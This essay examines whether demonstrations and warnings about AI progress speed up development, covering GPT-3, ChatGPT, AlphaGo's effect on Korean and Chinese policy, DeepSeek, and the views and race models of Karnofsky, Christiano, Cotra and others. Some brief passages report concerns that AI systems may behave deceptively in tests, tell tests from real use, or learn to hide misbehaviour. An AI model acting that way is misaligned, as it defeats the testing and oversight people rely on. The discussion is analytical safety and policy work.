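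Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of scale, another developer would have needed six more months to discover either (90% confidence interval: 1 to 18 months). This estimate is one researcher's judgement, and some evidence supports the lower end of the range. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind recalled that colleagues were already scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, although GPT-3 gave the work an extra push.

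The estimate is also more about the papers, which explained the method, than about any demonstration. Excitement about GPT-3 rose sharply only later, when people with access began posting its output on Twitter. The researcher couldn't tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement had influenced DeepMind and Google. In 2022, the LessWrong proposer suggested showing GPT-3's text to officials. They could have learned something from it, but DeepMind couldn't, because it had already had a better model for over a year.

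Google already had a chatbot, but its management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and reassigned teams to AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*. The New York Times reported, in an article carried by Deccan Herald, that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. In February, Google announced Bard, which ran on its existing language model, LaMDA.

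Google already knew how to build a chatbot, but ChatGPT showed it that the public wanted one and that its search business was in danger. Google was reacting to the release more than to the research, since ChatGPT was close to models that OpenAI had already been selling to software developers. Google would almost certainly have released a chatbot eventually, but probably not within three months. It is less clear how much the emergency sped up Google's research, because some of the reassigned staff may have been doing research already.

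### Talent

Publicity can bring useful people into AI if those with the right abilities hear about the field and find it promising enough to change jobs or degrees. A demonstration can reach and persuade a student who would never have read a research paper. The effect is slow because training takes years. Some apparent gains also come from moving people who already work in AI. For example, a Korean company that hires a researcher from Silicon Valley increases the number of AI researchers in Korea but not in the world.

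Both happened in South Korea after AlphaGo beat the country's Go champion, Lee Sedol, in March 2016. South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* reports that in 2017 LG Electronics set up an AI laboratory, the web company Naver held a networking event for AI talent in Silicon Valley, and Seoul National University began training students in AI theory with the phone company SK Telecom. The university would probably have expanded its AI teaching within a few years anyway, because the subject was growing everywhere.

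People can also join a field because somebody warned them about it. Yudkowsky had argued for years that AGI could destroy humanity. On 3 February 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said in the tweet that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

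Altman was teasing a critic, and nobody can check a ranking of who has done most to accelerate AGI. But he co-founded OpenAI, so he is a good source on why it was founded. The claim about DeepMind is weaker evidence of acceleration, because its founders already wanted to build AGI and might have found other investors. If finding them had taken an extra year, Yudkowsky's help saved at most a year.

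Concern about AI led to the founding of another leading developer. Transformer reports that researchers alarmed by the pace of progress at OpenAI left after GPT-3 to found Anthropic. They already worked in the field, so the number of researchers didn't change at first, but OpenAI gained a strong competitor.

Yudkowsky had this effect without a demonstration. Anyone who argues that AGI may come soon and would be extremely powerful also gives ambitious people a reason to build it. Some of the people he influenced may have made AI safer, which is part of a wider debate about whether such warnings do more good than harm.

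### Governments

Officials rarely follow AI research, so a demonstration can influence them more than it influences investors or rival developers. It influences them most when the public is also watching, because a government that does nothing then looks negligent. Having a foreign rival gives the government another reason to spend money on AI.

AlphaGo allows an unusual comparison between the effects of a published result and a public demonstration. In January 2016 DeepMind published a paper reporting that the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March it beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, in front of a huge audience. South Korea's government announced new funding only after the March match. The comparison is imperfect because Lee was a much stronger player than Fan, so beating him was also a greater technical achievement.

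#### South Korea

Two days after the match ended on 15 March, Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AI economy* reported that the science ministry had pledged 30 billion won ($25.7 million) for AI research and that the trade ministry had promised to increase its own funding significantly. The government soon announced 1 trillion won ($840 million) over five years, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. Part of this would support a research centre that several companies were setting up near Seoul.

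The match almost certainly affected the timing. The World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the science ministry's AI strategy as a response to "soaring public attention". Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post that the government had paid little attention to AI before the match, and that investing in AI became a popular catchphrase afterward.

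South Korea would probably have started a similar programme even without the match, since it already spent nearly 1% of its GDP on public research, and the US and China both published national AI plans within the next 16 months. If it had done so in 2017 or 2018, the match brought the programme forward by one or two years, which put the country's spending 200 to 400 billion won ahead of where it would have been.

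That money may not have achieved much. Korean researchers had mixed feelings about it because earlier state programmes had come with meddling and demands for quick results. In the 1990s, for example, the government had pressed scientists to produce a local alternative to the MS-DOS operating system. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing at KAIST, a leading technical university, said in 2017 that Korean AI had changed little, although government and business had at least started to see its importance.

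#### China

China's case is better known but less clear. People often call AlphaGo's victory China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in October 1957 caused panic in the US. On 20 July 2017, China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

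The defence analyst Elsa Kania judged in The Diplomat's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018) that AlphaGo's victory over Lee had "catalyzed in part" the decision to write the plan. The authorities had approved the drafting by July 2016, four months after the match. Two professors who had advised the government also told The New York Times that the Go defeats played a role, according to Quartz. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI, called the match a watershed because it was broadcast all over China (Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*).

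A second match, in May 2017, is a less plausible cause. AlphaGo beat China's champion, Ke Jie, less than two months before the plan came out, and Kai-Fu Lee mentions the two events together. But officials had already been working on the plan for about ten months when the match took place.

Several scholars think the Sputnik story overstates the influence of AlphaGo, or of geopolitics in general. Zeng found that 14 provinces had announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, so the national plan largely upgraded what local governments were already doing. Eleven of those plans date from 2015, before the match. Some of the nine from 2016 may have followed it, though Guangdong published its plan for intelligent manufacturing in February, before the match. The provinces mainly wanted economic growth and competed for companies and talent.

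National politicians and companies had also taken an early interest in AI. Robin Li, head of the internet company Baidu, proposed a state-funded "China Brain" project in 2015, and the eventual national plan resembled it. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes the plan to China's tradition of central planning and to a science ministry trying to stay relevant. Kania, one of the co-authors, evidently saw no conflict between this explanation and a role for AlphaGo. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the plan to a broader economic strategy that included Made in China 2025, an industrial policy that predated the match.

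These accounts give good reason to think that China would have had a national AI plan without AlphaGo, but they explain less well why it started drafting one in mid-2016. The timing may be due to the match or to the AI strategies that the Obama administration published that year. A reasonable guess is that AlphaGo brought the plan forward by months, perhaps a year, and made it more ambitious.

China's 2017 plan then became publicity itself. According to NZ Herald, former US secretary of state John Kerry thought China would have been smarter to pursue its goal without announcing it, since Washington heard the announcement too. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began with the plan. In the following years defence companies used those fears to argue for more military AI, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion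 in 2024. AlphaGo accounts for only a small share of that increase, because it was one of several causes of the plan and the plan was one of several causes of the increase.

#### The United States after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. The investor Marc Andreessen called the model a "Sputnik moment". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump was right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had held American companies back.

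Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 can hardly have been the reason. The calls to race also predated R1. The next day Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", but he had been arguing this for years. R1 gave people like Wang and Andreessen a new example for an argument they were already making. US policy would probably have gone in much the same direction without R1.

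RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* also argues that DeepSeek's R1 was not a turning point. An article in American Affairs argues that commentators overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, and that they were surprised because they had been complacent about China. Americans who had followed Chinese AI closely had less reason to be alarmed.

A government can also start racing against a rival that isn't trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race between the US and China began as a fiction and to a significant degree remains one, promoted by people who stand to gain from it. In 2017, according to Transformer, Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI, saying that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded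 that this was a sales pitch. Altman had no Chinese system to show them, and the lack of a demonstration may have helped the officials resist.

### The Einstein–Szilard letter

Altman's comparison recalls a famous warning that helped start a weapons programme. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. They warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Szilard feared a German bomb and wanted the US government to support research on nuclear chain reactions.

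Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee, which obtained $6,000 for the first experiments. Progress was slow until 1941, when a British report concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Manhattan Project began the following year. The British report would probably have prompted an American project even without the letter, so the letter can't have saved more than about two years, and the slow start suggests it saved much less. Germany didn't come close to building a bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

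The parallel with AI is limited. Einstein and Szilard wrote privately to Roosevelt and asked for research, whereas most people who warn the public about AGI want precautions. But Roosevelt responded to a danger from a foreign power by trying to develop the technology first, as many American politicians have responded to China's AI. Physicists had also published the discovery of nuclear fission by early 1939, and German scientists had begun their own uranium work before Einstein signed the letter, so keeping it secret could not have stopped the idea from spreading.

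### Product launches and campaigns

The largest effects in these cases came from developers. When a company releases a product to millions of people, it earns money, attracts investors and learns what customers want. It may also use the product to speed up its own research, and its rivals have to respond. A campaigner who shows a few officials what an existing product can do has none of these effects, and OpenAI's competitors would learn nothing from a slide of DALL-E 2 pictures.

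Developers can also slow AI development by delaying publication of their work. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have and that DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine months. It thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. Campaigners can't cause a comparable slowdown by choosing not to show people a product that is already on the market.

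Campaigners are most likely to speed up AI development through governments, since their audiences include officials who have seen little of AI. An hour with a minister who controls a large research budget could have more effect than a video with a million views. But an official who saw DALL-E 2 in a briefing in May 2022 would have heard about ChatGPT within a year anyway, so the briefing could have brought forward a decision to fund AI by perhaps only a few months.

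The message that accompanies a demonstration also affects how officials respond. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. A campaigner who invokes China to get attention makes it more likely that officials will respond by trying to beat China. Showing the same system but talking about its failures, or about what outside auditors should check, gives them less reason to do so.

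In late 2026, one more demonstration of AI progress speeds up development much less than it would have in 2022. More than a billion people use AI, and every large investor and government already knows that it is advancing quickly. If a campaign accidentally attracted $100 million of new investment, that would be less than 0.1% of the several hundred billion dollars that American companies spend on data centres. The main exception is a demonstration that shows a developer's secret method works. A rival with enough computing power could save months by learning this, as DeepMind and Google may have done with GPT-3.

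## Whether the warning is worth the acceleration

In 2023 several people who wanted more caution about AI tried to work out whether publicising its progress did more good than harm. They had little data, so they relied on experience, rough estimates and one another's opinions. Two groups of researchers also built mathematical models of the narrower question of whether a race to develop a dangerous technology gets safer or riskier when competitors know how strong their rivals are.

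### Karnofsky's case for saying more

*Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Holden Karnofsky, 2023) describes how a warning about AI can backfire. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, imagines someone who wants to tell a friend that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without first believing that AI could be so powerful, so the speaker starts there. But that claim is also much easier to understand than the warning. The friend may accept it, miss the warning, and try to help the right company or country build powerful AI first.

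Demonstrations are especially prone to this problem. One commenter on Karnofsky's post observed that people can easily see an impressive demonstration, while the arguments about risk are often technical and hard to follow.

Karnofsky worried most about people in and around governments, particularly in national security. He thought they cared much more about staying ahead of other countries than about dangers that all countries share. He said he had seen warnings backfire in several significant cases but chose not to describe them, so nobody can check them. Altman's account of how Yudkowsky's warnings helped lead to OpenAI describes a similar case, but nobody has measured how often warnings backfire.

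He therefore advised against spreading the message that powerful AI is coming soon without other messages alongside it. He had similar doubts about saying only that AI is dangerous. "Dangerous" suggests "powerful", and people with a vague idea of the danger may relax too early when one visible problem goes away. He wanted people to hear these points as well:

- AI with goals its makers didn't intend could come into conflict with all humans, including the people who built it.
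- AI systems could behave deceptively, so good behaviour in tests may be misleading.
- Developers should show that a system is safe before they deploy it.
- Research on making AI do what people intend is good for society.
- Companies and other institutions may have to act in unusual ways, such as putting safety ahead of shareholders.
- The world isn't ready for AI this powerful.

The first point discourages a race most, because winning doesn't protect the winner. Another commenter wanted to go further and warn only about building AI too quickly, not about building it carelessly. That makes sense, since most governments consider themselves careful and could take a warning about carelessness as a reason to get ahead of everyone else.

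Karnofsky favored some effort to raise awareness over none. Without any, he thought, the world might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would know about the risks or be working on them. In his own series of essays, he discussed misaligned AI before saying how soon powerful AI might come, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out. A presenter could similarly explain the danger before showing the system, though nobody seems to have tested whether the order matters.

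In January 2023, one reader thought the risk of acceleration was already shrinking. He posted about AI safety on LinkedIn, where everyone was seeing posts about ChatGPT, so he doubted that his own posts would alert anyone to AI's potential. That argument is much stronger today.

### Christiano's estimate

In July 2023 Paul Christiano made a more favourable estimate for a related kind of publicity. He ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, and he wanted the team to publish more about what AI systems could and couldn't do. This would include test results, descriptions of the systems' strengths and weaknesses, and some details of how to build agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

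He expected most of the benefit to come from correcting underestimates. A developer that underestimates its own model may not protect it well enough from theft, or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and clearer evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend.

He expected little acceleration because the people advancing AI already knew what it could do. Many of them were working about as fast as they could, and money was only one of the things they needed. Outsiders, including officials, had more to learn. He also doubted that researchers depended on published evaluations for new ideas. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

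#### The arithmetic of a day gained now

Christiano also thought that later delays would partly cancel out any acceleration. Investors who spend more on AI today use up some of the easy improvements, and they then find it harder to increase spending further. Suppose AI development moves forward by one day now and this gives back *r* days later. If a day of preparation later is worth *v* times as much as a day now, then:

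net cost = 1 − *r* × *v*

Christiano guessed that *r* was 0.5 for work on agents, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. For technical safety research he put *v* at about 2, because researchers could study failures in systems much closer to the ones they were worried about. He thought *v* could be much higher, especially for policy, since governments respond more as AI becomes more capable.

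| Days given back later (*r*) | Value of a later day (*v*) | Net cost, in days of preparation now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | −0.8 (a gain) |
| 0.5 | 4 | −1 (a gain) |

Within Christiano's range for *r*, acceleration could be almost as bad as it first appears or good enough to seek out. He thought more investment in AI was probably harmful on balance, but much less harmful than many people feared, and he didn't recommend seeking acceleration out.

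He based these guesses on how he thought AI investment had developed over the previous ten years, and he gave no data for either number. He argued that *r* must average zero across all kinds of spending, because if everything in AI moves forward by a day, AGI arrives exactly a day sooner. It is higher for neglected work and lower for work that already gets a lot of money. In 2023 he contrasted the billions of dollars going into larger language models with what he thought might be only millions going into agents. He put *r* well below zero for more and better computing hardware. If *r* were −0.2 and *v* were 2, the net loss would be 1.4 days.

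A figure of 0.5 is therefore hard to defend for demonstrations in late 2026. Agents are now a main product of the leading developers, so there are fewer neglected improvements to use up. Much of the new money that publicity attracts also goes into data centres, mostly to buy computing hardware.

His conclusion can hold even if he is fairly far off about *r*. Suppose his ratio of between 5 and 10 assumed that *r* was 0.4 and *v* was 2, which makes the net cost 0.2 days. If *r* is really zero, the cost is 1 day, five times as much, and the ratio falls to between 1 and 2. The benefits would still at least equal the cost, but there would be little room for him to have overestimated them too.

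Also, the ratio is for detailed evaluations, which have more benefits than public demonstrations. OpenAI learns nothing about the security of its models, for example, when Altman has ChatGPT write a bill for Congress. A demonstration can still inform officials, which was an important part of Christiano's argument. It also has a smaller downside than an evaluation in one respect, because it reveals nothing about how to build a better agent.

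#### Objections from readers

Christiano also argued that better agents might even be good for safety, because they worked in steps that people could read and could reach a given level of ability using weaker models. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He expected developers to get the best agents by training them on complicated tasks from start to finish, and thought this would make them hard to audit.

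Habryka's expectation has held up fairly well. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, the host, Rob Wiblin, said that developers had brought back reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. He added that research had supported the worry that models trained not to misbehave can learn to hide their misbehaviour. But Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, so this weakens only one part of Christiano's argument.

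Another reader worried that developers would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities. The reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models, so that no company could advertise its score. A presenter could similarly show officials what AI can do without saying whose model did it.

### Cotra's survey

Ajeya Cotra faced a similar decision later in 2023, when she wanted Open Philanthropy to fund better measurements of what language models could do. Open Philanthropy published two calls for proposals, and the broader one also covered demonstrations. In it, Open Philanthropy invited interactive experiences that would help people understand AI progress, and gave as an example the model comparisons that Sage, AI Digest's parent charity, had made with FAR AI.

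Cotra expected the work to make superhuman AI arrive sooner. She thought this harm was smaller than the benefits of convincing people that such AI was near, if it was, and of making it possible to tie precautions to capabilities. Her reasoning was close to that behind the 2022 proposal, except that she stated the harm openly.

She was also worried about the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders can each start a project alone and nine think it harmful, the tenth can still go ahead, so projects tend to be started by whoever overrates them most. To check that she wasn't that person, Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on reducing extreme risks from AI for several years. Thirty replied:

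| View of the funding plan | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would have favoured the plan or leaned that way. Support was less enthusiastic than it appears from the totals, though, since 11 of the 30 who replied described their first instinct as torn.

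Nate Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He agreed that some visibility into capabilities was probably necessary, but feared that evaluations would give a false sense of security. He also thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities appeared, and wanted people to work on hard limits straight away instead. Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on the project. He thought a $5 million project to train advanced models in many game environments would be bad, while smaller projects costing less than $1 million were probably good.

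A reader objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the respondents herself, and opened her email with "I want to launch". Respondents gave their names, so anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason not to call her plan harmful, although Soares and others did express doubts. Her husband, Christiano, was a respondent, and she disclosed their marriage when explaining why his organisation's evaluation team couldn't apply for the money.

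The survey is good evidence that Cotra wasn't acting against the wishes of most of the specialists she asked. It is much weaker evidence that the benefits outweigh the harm, because the respondents had no better data than Christiano did. Most of them (25) rated their views as largely independent, but people in a small field read the same arguments and can easily make the same mistake. Open Philanthropy stopped accepting proposals under this call in May 2024 to focus on other priorities.

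### Models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examined a reason for secrecy that doesn't depend on anyone misunderstanding the danger. Their model of a race to build powerful AI works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
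3. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others are doing. In one example, there are two teams, their enmity is 1, and µ is 2.

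If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose full safety, so the risk of disaster is zero. A team that cut its safety by 1 percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But it already wins half the time, and each of those wins would now carry a 1-point risk of disaster, so it would lose the same half point to disaster and gain nothing overall.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams choose less safety because they expect to be behind. In this example, a team's best level of safety is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses 25% safety. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk of disaster is 33%.

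If everyone knows everything, the result depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the leader chooses a safety level of 80%. The second team can then overtake by choosing just under 50%, which gives it almost an even chance of success instead of none. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 30%, where the second team could overtake only by giving up all safety. A leader who is at least 1 ahead can stay fully safe. The average risk is 42%.

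The same formulas give the risk with a third team:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capabilities | 42% | 53% |

In this example, making capabilities public adds about 8 percentage points of risk to a two-team race in which each team knew only its own capabilities. Adding a third team to that race adds 17 points, so publicity increases risk more by attracting a new competitor than by informing the existing ones.

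Less hostile teams take fewer risks. When two teams know each other's capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. Low enmity can also make openness safer than secrecy. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. A presenter who talks about beating China may therefore do harm by making the competitors more hostile.

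#### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, thought this unrealistic, because research involves luck. They modelled two states and made the winner partly random:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If *m* is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever either does. Suppose two states are equally capable and one cuts its safety from 100% to 90%, which gives it a lead of 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if *m* is 1, to 65% if *m* is 6, and to 88% if *m* is 20.

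In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge makes the race safer, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less hard, and states that are close gain too little from cutting corners to make it worthwhile.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US built up its forces quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information might have slowed the American programme. But in this example a state spent more because it thought it was behind, whereas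 the model is about states with fixed budgets cutting safety.

It is hard to say how decisive a lead in AI is. The researchers expected openness to help in the early stages of a technology, when progress is uncertain, and to become more dangerous as the results of investment become predictable. METR's fairly steady trend suggests AI progress has become more predictable. But DeepSeek and Moonshot have released models that rivalled the best American ones, so an early lead doesn't guarantee victory.

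A demonstration could make a race seem more decisive. Someone who sees four generations of models improve as developers spend more may conclude that more spending reliably produces progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk.

#### What the models leave out

Neither model fits a campaigner's demonstration of an existing product, because rival developers learn nothing about one another from it. The models fit better when a company reveals what an unreleased system can do, as OpenAI did with its mathematics manuscripts in October 2026.

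Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that the number of competitors and their budgets are fixed, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Publicity speeds up AI mainly by attracting competitors and money, so their comparison of secrecy and openness leaves out most of the acceleration that publicity causes. Armstrong and colleagues let the number of teams vary, but in their model a demonstration can't lead new teams to enter.

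Both models also leave out the main benefit of a warning, which is that people who learn about the danger can become more careful. In the models, every competitor already knows exactly how much danger it creates by cutting corners. In reality, a developer or minister who thinks the risk is zero would have no reason to pay for safety even without a rival, and convincing that person could help a great deal.

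The assumption also shows a limit to Karnofsky's advice. The teams in the first model know that a disaster would hurt the winner as much as anyone else, but they still run a 42% risk of disaster when they are hostile and know one another's capabilities. People who understand that AI could harm its own makers have a reason to be careful, but they also need some way to trust or restrain their rivals.

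In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. The 2025 essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives another reason, which is that rivals can interpret the same uncertain evidence differently, so a precaution that seems reasonable to one side may look like aggression to the other. A country might demonstrate a system to warn about AI, and its rival might take the demonstration as a threat.

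### Later views

Karnofsky, who was working at Anthropic by July 2025, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that many developers want to go fast, either because they don't believe in the risks or because they accept them. He was disagreeing with a common description of developers as reluctantly keeping up with rivals. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who considered AI very dangerous stopped working on its capabilities. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large financial interest in it and a reason to favour the view that leaving the race would achieve little.

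If Karnofsky is right, one more person joining the race after a demonstration speeds it up very little, so publicity does less harm than his 2023 post implies. Companies are also unlikely to slow down voluntarily, and he said that getting the risk really low would require government policy. Informing officials is therefore more valuable, provided they learn about AI's dangers as well as its power.

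Cotra has found that people who expect AGI soon don't always expect great change. She told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York in 2024 where about seven of the ten thought AI that could do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030. Eight of the ten thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about this, some replied that AGI might mean something much milder, or that it more or less existed already.

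She thinks people's concern depends heavily on how much they expect AI to speed up science and industry. In her experience, people who want faster AI development often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. People who fear a catastrophe may expect the change to take a year or less, and would like to stretch it to ten years. Someone who wants to speed up a slow process could therefore become more cautious after learning that it was already fast. To them, evidence that AI is automating research would matter more than an earlier predicted date for AGI.

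Cotra now works at METR. In an interview Wiblin published, she asked AI companies to report their best internal test scores every three months, including those of unreleased models. She also wanted to know how much of their code AI both wrote and reviewed. She doubted that test scores alone would make anyone sound the alarm, because models keep reaching the top of one test and researchers then write a harder one. She thought the clearest signal would be a company noticing that AI was speeding up its discoveries.

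Reports like these would tell rivals how close they were, which is the kind of openness studied in the two race models. Cotra thinks this openness may still be necessary, because small government agencies can't interpret the evidence quickly enough by themselves or create the common knowledge needed to raise an alarm.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who answered "positive" in Cotra's survey, has since proposed combining openness with a slower pace. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe his team's "Plan A", which would replace the race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development. If governments could enforce the slower pace, companies that found themselves closely matched would have less to gain from cutting corners.
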